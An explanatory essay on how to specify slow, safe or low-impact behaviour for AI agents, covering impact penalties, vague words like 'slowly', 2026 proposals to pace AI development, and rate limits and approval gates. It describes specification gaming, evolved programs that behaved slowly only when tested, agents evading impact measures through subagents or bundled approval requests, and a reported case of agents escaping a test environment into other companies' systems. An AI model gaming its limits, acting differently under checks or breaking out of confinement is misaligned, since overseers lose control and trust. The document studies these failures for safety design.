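# Specifying slow or low-impact behaviour for AI systems

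## What a limit on speed or impact asks of an AI system

A person who sets a limit on speed or impact wants an AI system to finish a task while acting slowly, changing little, or both. A *pace limit* restricts how fast a system acts or how fast it changes things. A *low-impact objective* rewards a system for doing the task while changing little else. By 2012 researchers were trying to express such limits mathematically for hypothetical machines far more powerful than any that existed. Later work moved to simulated agents in small worlds, and people now set these limits in ordinary language for assistants that handle their mail, files and code.

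Suppose a woman with 9,000 messages in her inbox asks a mail assistant to tidy it slowly, without changing much. Her request is a *specification*, which is any statement of what a system should do, whether a formula, a reward or a written instruction. It is also *underspecified*, because it leaves open choices that matter to her. "Slowly" could mean handling one message a minute or waiting a week before permanently deleting anything.

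### The inbox in the terms of reinforcement learning

Most formal work on these limits uses terms from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by scoring what it does. The *agent* is whatever acts, here the assistant. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, here every message, folder, filter and draft. An *action* is anything the agent can do next, such as filing a message, deleting it, writing a filter or waiting. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher total reward on average.

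Designers usually apply *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 and one step a minute, a reward of 1 for a tidy inbox is worth 0.95 if the agent finishes in five minutes and 0.55 if it takes an hour. The slower job earns little more than half as much, even though nobody asked the agent to hurry. TurnTrout and Multicore give a physical example in *Impact Regularization*, where an agent is rewarded for crossing a room and its best policy under discounting is to sprint across and leave a huge mess behind. A request to go slowly may therefore conflict with a preference for speed that discounting has already created.

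These terms also apply to an assistant built on a language model. Its developers may have used rewards to train it, but the owner who types an instruction usually has no reward to edit. Her words become part of the state, and how the trained policy responds to them depends on its training.

### The task and the manner of doing it

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into a part that scores the task and a part that covers how the agent should treat its surroundings, whatever the task. They think designers are more likely to get the second part wrong, because designers naturally focus on the task, while the second part has to cover everything else that could happen. They connect this to the *frame problem*, an old difficulty in AI that arises because a prediction about an action has to include what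 stays the same as well as what changes.

The standard illustration comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but would also need penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else the robot could damage. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task. Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggest that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

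The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change to the surroundings that the task did not require. In the inbox, a side effect might be a deleted lease or a reply sent to a former employer. Lindner and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for effects that remain even when the agent follows the optimal policy for its reward. Their definition excludes accidents that happen because a robot is only partly trained, which more training may prevent. It includes the vase, because the policy that breaks it earns more reward.

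A general penalty on change could replace a long list of specific prohibitions, such as not breaking vases. People have already arranged most surroundings to suit themselves, so a disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help. Both papers rely on this observation. Amodei and colleagues add that side effects are similar across tasks, so a solution for one task might work for others. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

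The argument works well for a box and a vase. It is weaker for the inbox, because the owner asked for tidying out of dissatisfaction with its present state. The changes she wants and the changes she fears also affect the same messages. Filing 9,000 of them is a large change by almost any measure, and someone still has to decide how much of that change is part of the task.

### Reward, instruction and outside restriction

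A designer can build a limit into the reward by subtracting a penalty for impact from the task score, so that training produces a policy with the limit built in. A user can state the limit in a written instruction, as the inbox owner does, and its effect then depends on how the trained system interprets her words. The limit can also be enforced outside the system. For example, the mail provider can refuse to delete anything, or accept only ten commands an hour, whatever the assistant attempts.

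Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as explained in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), draws a related distinction between capability control, which restricts what a system can do so that it poses no threat whatever its motives, and motivation selection, which shapes those motives. A penalty in the reward is a form of motivation selection. Loosely, so is a written instruction, since it works only if the system is disposed to follow it.

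An outside restriction has the great advantage that nobody needs to trust the system's interpretation of "slowly", but it is blunt. A cap of ten commands an hour does not stop a single command that creates a filter and moves all 9,000 messages at once, and a ban on deletion protects the spam as well as the lease. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, suggests combining physical confinement with a system that has no wish to leave.

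### Why a small condition looks easier to state

"Filter spam in this account" is a harmless goal for a weak AI system, but Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a very powerful system could also achieve it by shutting down the entire internet. The usual fix is to add safety clauses, such as not killing anyone, not imprisoning anyone, and not reducing happiness or liberty, but the list has to grow with the system's power. Armstrong and Levinstein propose replacing the list with one general condition, that the system have low impact on the world. Under that condition, the system would filter a few more messages and otherwise do nothing disruptive, even if its goal were carelessly stated.

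Bostrom's version is "domesticity", in which a system's own motives keep it working "on a small scale, within a narrow context". He thinks this might be more feasible than specifying how a superintelligence should behave in the world at large, which seems extremely difficult because it would mean settling every trade-off in every situation. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) adds that reduced impact "gives us time to correct errors". If the designer has got the task wrong, the damage stays small enough to repair.

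That second reason does not depend on superintelligence. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) warns that an agent asked to "organize my files" might delete what it takes for duplicates and move the rest into new folders. The company's later *Trustworthy agents* (2026) says more generally that agents working with less human oversight have more room to misread what their users intended. Telling such an agent "don't change much" is an easy way for a user to guard against misunderstandings she cannot list in advance.

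The small condition may not be easier. Philosophical Disquisitions raises the worry that the machine's understanding of a small, contained impact has to match ours, which is a considerable engineering problem. Even a system that only answers questions might acquire vast resources to make sure its answers are correct. One commenter on *Superintelligence 14* was surprised that Bostrom considered domesticity the easier route, because Bostrom himself had argued that even the goal of making exactly ten paperclips could lead a system to spread computing hardware across the universe.

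Armstrong and Levinstein concede that every action or inaction physically alters the whole future, so "low impact" has to mean no *important* impact. Deciding what is important still requires designers to state some values. This is probably less work than writing the full list of safety clauses, but it saves less work than it first appears to.

### From reduced impact to side effects

In his 2012 post, Armstrong asked for help with the mathematics of a set-up in which one AI writes the code for another and sends it down a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. The penalty is the difference between the futures the first AI predicts if the code gets through and if it is erased. To compare these futures, Armstrong suggested using a huge number of separate measurements, from the GDP of every country to the volume of sewage pumped through every city.

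One commenter raised an objection that has persisted. Tiny disturbances spread, through the weather for instance, so a machine under this penalty might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the course it would have taken without the machine. Another commenter replied that the machine can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1 point, no plan with a penalty above 1 is worth carrying out, so the designer needs a measure that reliably gives the nanotechnology plan a penalty above 1 while giving some useful plan a penalty smaller than its value. Much of the later literature is about finding such a measure.

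A second post, Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), tied the idea to Bostrom's term and worked through a deliberately unrealistic case. A machine builds a paperclip inside a box, and after an hour an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box. Armstrong assumes that the machine could easily get out, and asks whether it would still be motivated to under the penalty. It might do nothing, optimise the universe or, as intended, build a paperclip or two. If the machine predicts better than its designers expected, it foresees more consequences of its own small acts, so its penalty rises and doing nothing becomes more attractive. Armstrong counted this as a security feature, but granted that a machine that always does nothing has failed. A sequel later that year, *Reduced impact AI*, replaced the antimatter scenario with one involving a laser on the moon and an approaching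 comet, and still described the approach as incomplete.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues moved the problem from extreme scenarios, which they thought invited needless speculation, to a robot that cleans offices. Most later experiments try to prevent what they called "side effects." According to TurnTrout and Multicore, research has since concentrated on preserving either the agent's ability to reach many different states of the world or its ability to achieve a set of additional goals.

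### Satisfying the letter of a specification

A system can also fail on the task itself while scoring well. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. (Amodei and colleagues call much the same thing reward hacking.) In one of its examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and stacking it is fairly difficult, so the agent flipped it upside down where it lay. This put the bottom face on top and earned the reward.

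A fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to miss until someone has watched the flip. Krakovna and colleagues also note that a poor learning algorithm might never find such a trick, while a very good one might, so a precise specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

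Adding a limit gives the agent a second specification to game. The mail assistant could move all 9,000 messages into a new folder named "Old", one every ten seconds. The job would take 25 hours, delete nothing and add only one folder. It would empty the inbox without clearly violating the instruction, but the owner would be no better off.

### What any such limit has to settle

Someone has to make seven choices to rule out the folder named "Old" without also ruling out useful work. If an instruction doesn't state these choices, the system's training and design determine them.

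| Part of the limit | The choice | In the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What "slow" or "little" refers to | Hours elapsed, commands per hour, messages moved, or how easily the owner can find things |
| Baseline | The state of the world to compare with | Monday's inbox, or the inbox as it would stand on Friday had the assistant done nothing |
| Measure | How to turn the difference into a number | Whether deleting a lease counts for more than archiving a newsletter |
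| Weight | How much impact counts against success at the task | How much tidiness would justify one lost message |
| Coverage | Whose actions count, and over what period | Whether the count includes a filter that deletes mail next month, or a second program that the assistant instructs |
| Effort | How hard the system searches for the best result | Stopping at a reasonably tidy inbox, or hunting for a perfect one |
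| Conduct where the limit is silent | What the system does about a case nobody foresaw | Asking, leaving the message alone, or guessing |

Lindner and colleagues organise their analysis around the baseline, the measure and the weight, which make up a penalty inside a reward. These depend on one another. A weight of 5 has no meaning until the designer has fixed the measure, because the weight also converts units of impact into units of reward. The measure depends on which quantities the designer uses to describe the world. Amodei and colleagues observe that, depending on that choice, a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

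Even a well-chosen penalty leaves difficulties with coverage, effort and silence. TurnTrout and Multicore point to work on how an agent can get round existing impact measures through *subagents*, separate systems that it creates or instructs to act for it. It is also unclear whether a limit should cover effects that have not happened yet. Amodei and colleagues would prefer their cleaning robot to keep its water bucket away from delicate electronics altogether, even when it has no plan to clean anything near them.

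Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact value as a signal that the designer should give feedback, instead of deducting impact from the agent's score. An assistant built that way would stop when it reached the lease and write to the owner.

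## What slow, safe and minimal can mean

The owner who asked the assistant to tidy her inbox slowly did not say which quantity she meant, what rate would count as slow, or whether the assistant could keep working while she slept.

A word is *ambiguous* if it has several distinct senses, and *vague* if a sense has no sharp boundary. An instruction can also be underspecified because a detail is missing. Naming the quantity removes the ambiguity, and giving a number removes the vagueness. It is easy to fix one of these problems and overlook the others. "No more than 30 an hour" gives a precise number, but it could mean 30 commands or 30 messages.

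### Why "slow" needs a comparison

Linguists class "slow", like "tall" and "heavy", as a *gradable adjective*, a word for a property that things have to a greater or lesser degree. Kennedy's *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* surveys theories of how such words work. The sorites paradox is that taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves no sand. The same reasoning applies to speed. If 25 edits an hour is slow, then surely 26 is too, and enough steps of that size make 10,000 edits an hour slow. In *Vagueness and linguistics*, van Rooij calls a word tolerant if small changes in a thing make no difference to whether the word applies to it.

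On one common analysis, "tall" relates a person to a degree of height and is true if the person's height is at least that degree. "Kim is six feet tall" states the degree, but for "Kim is tall" the listener has to infer a threshold from context, often using a *comparison class*, the group against which the speaker is judging Kim. Kennedy's example is a line-up of two people, 1.75 and 1.5 metres tall. A witness can call the first "the tall one" even if 1.75 metres would not count as tall among adult American men.

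For an AI agent, the comparison class is rarely obvious. Twenty-five edits an hour is slow for software but fast for a human editor. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, offers a more extreme class in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he contrasts the speed of AI with that of political institutions. He likens the institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Almost any editor is fast by that standard.

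Comparatives avoid the problem of setting a threshold. Kennedy explains that comparatives such as "taller than" are not vague, at least for properties with a single dimension, because they require only that one degree exceed another. "Work more slowly than yesterday" is therefore a sharp test once the user has chosen what to measure. However, it can require very little change, since an agent that made 600 edits yesterday can pass by making 599 today.

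"Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds wrong if Kim is only five millimetres taller, although "Kim is taller than Lee" is still true. By the same logic, "be slow compared with yesterday" would rule out 599 edits, which "be slower than yesterday" allows. But it would also bring back the vagueness, since nobody can say exactly how big the difference has to be.

### Seven readings of one day's work

Suppose the office manager of a charity asks an agent to update a 3,000-page staff handbook slowly. Over the next 24 hours the agent makes 600 edits, one every 2.4 minutes, each to a different page. Each edit takes 20 seconds of computing time. The manager needs about two minutes to check an edit, but the agent never stops for approval. She could reasonably have meant any of the following thresholds by "slowly".

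| Reading of "slow" | A possible threshold | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Spend at least a day on the work | Worked for 24 hours | Meets it |
| Actions per hour | At most 30 edits an hour | 25 an hour | Meets it |
| Computation used | At most 4 hours of computing time a day | 3 hours 20 minutes | Meets it |
| Rate of change in the world | At most 5% of the pages a day | Changed 20% | Breaks it |
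| Pauses for approval | Stop for approval after every 50 edits | Never stopped | Breaks it |
| Speed relative to human review | No more edits than the manager can check in an eight-hour day, about 240 | 600 | Breaks it |
| Growth in the system's own ability | No changes that make the agent faster or more capable | Edited only the handbook | Meets it |

The agent was slow on four readings and too fast on three. The word "slow" is ambiguous because it could refer to any row of the table, and vague because it doesn't set a threshold for any of them. If the manager had drawn the line at 20 edits an hour instead of 30, the agent would have been too fast on that reading as well. The word also leaves open whether the limit covers one agent or all its copies together. The table applies the limit to a single agent, but four copies working in parallel could each stay at 25 edits an hour and make 2,400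 edits between them in a day.

The number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure of how much it changes. A single edit to a shared template could change 600 pages. The agent could also spend the day correcting 600 commas on a single page, which hardly anyone would notice.

People seldom want slowness for its own sake, and knowing why they want it can help clarify what they mean by "slow". If the manager wants to catch mistakes before staff act on them, her checking speed matters most. At 600 edits a day, the agent would finish all 3,000 pages in five days, but she would have checked only 1,200 by then, leaving a backlog of 1,800. If she wants to keep the computing bill down, her checking speed is irrelevant. Rate limits and clocks can enforce a number only after someone has decided what to count.

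### What counts as safe

"Safe" can mean harmless, unlikely to harm, reversible or authorised. If one of the 600 edits gives the wrong assembly point for a fire drill and the manager corrects it before anyone needs it, the edit is harmless in its outcome but unsafe because of the risk the agent took in making it. The edit is reversible because the manager can restore the old text, although she could not recall an automatic email that had already sent the wrong location to 80 people. If she had asked the agent to update only the price lists, the edit would also be an *out-of-scope action*, one that the user's request did not authorise, whether or not it does harm.

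"Unlikely to harm" also needs a unit, such as a single edit or a whole day's work. Suppose each edit independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a harmful error. Most people would probably accept that risk for a single edit, but over a day of 600 edits the chance of at least one harmful error is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. The manager and the agent could therefore agree that each edit was safe but disagree about whether the day's work was safe overall.

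Linguists distinguish words like "tall", whose threshold depends on context, from words like "flat", which can have a fixed standard. In *Scale Structure and the Semantic Typology of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally (2002) connect such differences to whether a word's scale is open or closed, and to which degree modifiers the word accepts. "Completely safe" sounds natural and "completely slow" does not, which suggests that the scale of safety has an endpoint at zero risk. An agent that had to be completely safe could not make a single edit, because any edit carries some risk. If it only has to be "safe enough", it needs a threshold, and where that threshold lies is vague.

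Replacing "safe" with "safer" may not make an instruction precise. Kennedy cautions that comparatives of words with several dimensions, such as "clever" and "good", may not be as sharp as "taller than". "Safe" seems to be one of these words. If one edit is less likely to do harm and another is easier to undo, neither is clearly safer.

### Least change or least effort

"Minimal", taken strictly, is ambiguous rather than vague. "Make minimal edits" could mean changing the handbook as little as possible or doing as little work as possible. Once the user has fixed the task and the quantity to minimise, the word refers to a definite point.

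"Minimal" can mean the least change or the least effort, and the two can require different actions. Suppose the charity changes its phone number, and the old number appears on 200 pages, 14 of which are records of past events that should keep it. Making the least change means correcting the other 186 pages, which requires the agent to read all 200. The least effort is one find-and-replace command, which corrupts the 14 records. An agent could save still more effort by correcting only the front page. Under either meaning, the task has to stay fixed, because otherwise the agent could minimise change or effort by doing nothing.

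### How language models turn vague words into amounts

When a user types "slowly" or "change it slightly", a language model has to turn the word into an amount. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5 does this with ten English words ranging from "slightly" to "drastically". The model controlled how a role's working time was split among three tasks, and could act only by passing numbers to a software tool. Some prompts said only that architects should spend slightly (or considerably, or drastically) more time on innovation. Others also gave the current share of time, at one of ten values between 0 and 89%. Tabach ran each prompt 30 times at each of two randomness settings, for 6,620 runs including a few controls.

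The ten words produced only five different median answers when randomness was at its lowest setting and the prompt gave no current share. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50% in every run. "Drastically" and "dramatically" had a median of 70%. "Moderately" had the lowest median, 45%, below "slightly". Tabach suspects that the model interpreted it as advice to keep things moderate, which would make it a case of ambiguity.

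The answers may bunch at 50% partly because the prompts left out the current share. Without it, "slightly more" could mean almost any amount, and Tabach suggests that 50% may have been a hedge. When the prompts gave a current share and it was low, the model's answers for weak and strong words differed much more, by about 40 percentage points from a start of 0 or 5%.

That gap shrank to 5 points at a start of 50%, and from 75% all ten words led to the same answer, 80%. Across all the prompts that gave a starting share, that share accounted for about 78% of the variation in the ranked answers and the choice of word for about 8%. These figures come from separate tests, so they are not parts of one total. Smaller steps near a ceiling are sensible, but a user who asked for a drastic increase and one who asked for a slight increase would both be surprised to get the same figure. Tabach cites older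 research in which people disagreed widely about which numbers vague expressions stood for but generally kept the expressions in order.

The model's behaviour became less predictable at a starting share of 89%. In 121 of 300 runs it changed nothing, typically pointing out that the shares had to sum to 100%. Weaker words always produced a small adjustment, several stronger words produced no change in any run, and "drastically" usually raised the share to its maximum. A user who replaces a word with a slightly stronger one could therefore get no change or the largest change possible.

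The study tested one model in one artificial setting, with a scale of words that Tabach built and had not yet tested on people. All the words were used to request an increase, and a phrase meant to hold an agent back might work differently. But in the controls, where the prompt contained an exact number, the model reproduced it exactly, so it lost the distinctions when interpreting the words, not when using the tool.

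*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that results of this kind depend heavily on the model and the test. People infer "not all" from "some", and they draw this kind of inference more readily from certain words than from others. The researchers tested whether models show a similar gradient. When they measured the probabilities that the models assigned, the Qwen models had fairly flat gradients, with slopes between −0.28 and −0.31. When they asked the models about meaning, the slopes for Flan-T5, an older family of models, were often between −1 and −2 or steeper, but some Qwen conditions remained almost constant. A model may explain the difference between "slightly" and "considerably" well and still fail to act on it.

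### What the calls to pace AI would slow

Similar gaps appeared in 2026 in proposals to slow the development of AI itself. In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (the *frontier* is the most capable existing models). It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

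Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and "slightly vague". As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. They asked for a way to slow down and could leave the speed for later, so some vagueness is excusable. But the letter is also ambiguous about what should be slowed. In a longer quotation in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the signatories also write of pacing "frontier-wide progress", which is different from the automation of AI development. Human researchers could make models much more capable without automating their own jobs, and a company could automate a lot of research with little effect on capabilities.

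*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) is more explicit about the purpose. It proposes building AI at a "balanced rate", so that risk prevention has time to keep up with growing capabilities. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He is measuring pace by the calendar time it takes to reach a level of capability, although that level still needs to be defined. He also expects that progress "will still seem fast". Development would be slow compared with an unrestrained race, but fast compared with almost anything else.

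Others have proposed relative limits on the pace of AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted enough time "for society to harden" around new capabilities. A September letter from state lawmakers, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), tied pacing to progress on alignment and safety. As with the manager's limit on unchecked edits, developers can meet these limits by speeding up safety work as well as by slowing AI. But society adapts and safety research advances at different rates, so a pace that suits one may be too fast for the other.

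A pause sets the rate to zero, but its terms still have to specify which activity stops. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had to pause its own model training after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of at least two other companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the open letter, considers a rule requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. Frontier training would stop, but companies might generate training data in advance, and their staff could keep making the existing models more efficient.

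The group defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. It then offers several ways to measure and restrict it:

- **Computing power:** companies would have to use at least 70% for outside customers, for example, and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities.
- **The age of the tools:** companies could use an AI system for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier.
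- **Risk:** independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require it to stay below a 1% existential risk per month.

In the group's modelling, the age rule would allow faster progress than the computing quotas at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher levels, where the group thinks extra time is worth most. The group considers pace an imperfect proxy for risk and would prefer to limit risk directly. It calls its own example limit of 1% a month "enormously high". By comparison, US aviation rules allow a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

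A limit on risk comes closest to what people care about, but it is hard to check. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. AI Futures Project similarly worries that companies would pressure the assessors. Quotas on computing power are cruder but much easier to audit.

By the end of November, "slow" could mean a wait of a set number of days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legal "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the proposal as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. During that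 time, the company will not use the results of the training to improve the capabilities of future models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

A waiting period sets a minimum time between steps, but how much it slows development depends on the rest of the cycle. If a company produced a new model every 120 days and made no progress during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. In practice, the company could keep working with older models and human staff, so the delay would be smaller. The wait also doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last.

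"Speed limit" also has more than one sense. On the website Keep the Future Human, it means a cap on how fast a finished model runs. A model under that cap could start work on its successor the day its training ended, as long as it worked slowly. Under Amodei's rule, it would have to wait before starting that work, but could then run at full speed.

### When AI systems do the research

The introduction to an Institute for Progress essay calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the pacing debate. Amodei gives the reason in his September essay. He believes AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. When people did all the research, only companies and their staff had to follow a pace limit. Once AI agents do part of it, someone also has to turn the limit into instructions or restrictions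 for those agents, and "slow" is again open to all the same readings.

A company might tell an agent to work slowly on the company's training software. The agent makes ten edits in a day, uses little computing power and waits for a person to approve each edit. One of the edits lets the next model learn twice as much from the same data. The agent has followed the limits on actions and computation and the requirement for approval. It may also have followed the limit on growth in its own ability, because the gain goes to its successor. A user who wants to rule this out has to mention successors.

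The nine-month rule also requires a definition of AI research. AI Futures Project notes that auditors enforcing the rule would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as conducting or assisting with such research. The group would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to game. It expects most research to mix safety with capabilities. For example, a new model that spends its 14-day wait speeding up the company's safety tests may also shorten the time to the next training run.

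## Turning speed into something measurable

A designer who has decided what "slow" refers to still needs a way to measure it. The seven devices below measure different things, some by the agent's own steps and others by the *wall clock* (ordinary elapsed time).

| Device | What it counts | Clock | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | Delay before each reward | The agent's steps | Finishing early, by a short cut if there is one |
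| Cost per step | Steps taken | The agent's steps | Finishing early, or giving up on a long task |
| Step budget | Steps or tool calls in the whole task | The agent's steps | Packing more into each step, or answering too soon |
| Minimum delay | Seconds between one action and the next | Wall clock | Making each action bigger |
| Rate limit | Actions per hour | Wall clock | Bundling actions, or making them in bursts |
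| Cap on change per period | Pages, files or messages changed per day | Calendar | Spreading a big change over many days |
| Approval gate | Actions since the last approval | The approver's working day | Big requests that look easy to approve |

The first two devices make an agent hurry, and a designer may include them without thinking about pace at all.

### Discounting as an instruction to hurry

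Designers often discount future rewards to keep the total finite in a task that has no end. Discounting also creates a preference for speed, which can be calculated exactly. Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 1 in five steps by knocking over a vase, or in seven steps by walking around it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the goal is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, on the short path and 0.95⁷, or about 0.698, on the long one. The robot will break the vase unless the penalty for doing so exceeds the difference, about 0.075, a threshold the designer set unintentionally by choosing the discount factor.

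The required penalty depends on details unrelated to the vase. It falls to 0.019 with a discount factor of 0.99 and rises to 0.75 if the goal is worth 10. These figures assume that the penalty is not discounted. If the designer discounts it too and the vase breaks on the third step, it must exceed 0.088.

The advantage of the shorter path also depends on the length of the journey. If the two paths take 50 and 52 steps, the shorter path is worth only 0.0075 more. A robot with a fixed, undiscounted penalty of 0.05 would leave the vase intact on this long journey but break it on the short journey.

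A penalty per step creates a steadier pressure. At 0.02 a step, a two-step detour adds a penalty of 0.04 whether the goal is near or far. But a goal with a reward of 1 is then not worth reaching from more than 50 steps away, so the robot does better to stay where it is if standing still carries no penalty.

With a discount factor of exactly 1 and no penalty per step, the robot gains nothing from the short cut, so even a tiny penalty for breaking the vase protects it. But the robot also gains nothing by finishing today instead of next year. Rewarding slowness directly is worse. With a factor of 1.05, the goal would be worth 1.28 after five steps and 1.41 after seven. Its value would keep growing as long as the robot delayed, so without a deadline the robot would never finish. A cap on speed avoids this because it doesn't reward waiting.

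### Budgets, delays and gates

How tightly a step budget limits an agent depends on what counts as a step. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control simulated robots by writing code, counts each submitted program as one tool call, however many robot operations it contains. The benchmark therefore also sets a budget for the simulated time the robot spends acting. Without it, an agent could stay within its call budget by writing longer programs.

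Too small a budget produces unfinished work. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) varied how many tool calls an agent could make while searching a database to answer a question. With 10 calls, the agent ran out on 118 of the 258 questions in the largest set. With 30, it ran out on 11, and accuracy hardly improved beyond that. An agent with too few calls has to answer before it has found the data, but a user who asks for restraint usually wants the agent to take care.

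A minimum delay has a different weakness, because a fixed wait is seldom the right length. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) examines agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent that waits a fixed time after each click wastes time when the page loads quickly and acts on a half-loaded page when it loads slowly. The paper's alternative monitors the screen and lets the agent continue once nothing has changed for a short while. This reduced the share of premature steps from 9.6% to 2.6% and also cut idle time. A fixed ten-minute wait between edits has the same problem when the agent is waiting for a human reviewer, who may need less time if she is at her desk or more if she is at lunch.

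The effect of a rate limit depends on when the count resets. An agent limited to 30 edits an hour could make 30 at 9:59 and another 30 at 10:00 if the count resets on the hour. Applying the limit to any 60 consecutive minutes would prevent this, but copies of the agent could still multiply the total if each had its own allowance.

A cap on change per period limits how much can go wrong before someone looks, but it doesn't limit the total change. An agent that may change 5% of a handbook each day can rewrite all of it in 20 days. If nobody looks during that time, the cap has only delayed the result.

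An approval gate delays a step until a decision is made, rather than for a fixed number of seconds. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, the model can request a gated step but only an approver can allow it. Whether an agent waits when it is only told to is a separate question. The application supplies the approver as a function, so a developer could supply one that approves everything. Even with a human approver, an agent can make fewer requests by putting more into each one.

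The accounting can also go wrong. When an agent in *Concordat* hands work to another agent, part of its budget moves with the work. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have increased its own budget by handing over a negative one. The developers fixed this in the next version.

### Tokens, tools and the wall clock

Developers often measure a language model's work in *tokens*, the words or pieces of words it reads and writes. If a model only writes text, more tokens mean more time. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that this no longer holds when a model uses tools, because an agent may write one short command and then wait an hour for the result. In tests reported in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running tools took 54% to 73% of the elapsed time, depending on the model. An agent with a token limit can therefore still run programs all day, and a time limit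 may mostly restrict how much code an agent can run.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer networks, sets separate budgets for tool calls, tokens, elapsed time and the risk of making a harmful change. Risk is the hardest of the four to measure.

### The organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria, who studies evolution using self-copying computer programs, once tried to stop a population of these programs from getting faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) includes his case among 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field.

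Ofria's programs, which he called organisms, could perform tasks that made their code run faster, and so copy themselves faster. He wanted to know how organisms cope with a high rate of mutation. To study that separately from the benefits of speed, he tried to remove every mutation that increased the rate of copying. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that were faster than their parents and kept the rest in the population.

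The copying rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test, then returned to the population and copied quickly. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. The organisms needed no plan to deceive, because the test deleted only the fast copiers that revealed their speed.

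Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising because some organisms performed the tasks that sped them up only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could then speed up in the normal environment.

Ofria wanted to hold down the speed of the population over time. His first test measured speed on one fixed set of inputs, and his second measured a single sample of behaviour that varied from one occasion to the next. Only his last method tracked speed over time, and it worked. He followed copying rates down each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. A company that checks an AI agent's pace in a trial run and then stops checking is relying on something close to Ofria's first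 test.

### Other ways to satisfy a measure of speed

Programs have also exploited measures meant to reward speed. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movement. Instead, they grew tall and rigid and fell over, which counted as fast movement in such a short test. Some added a somersault to travel further. To rule this out, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

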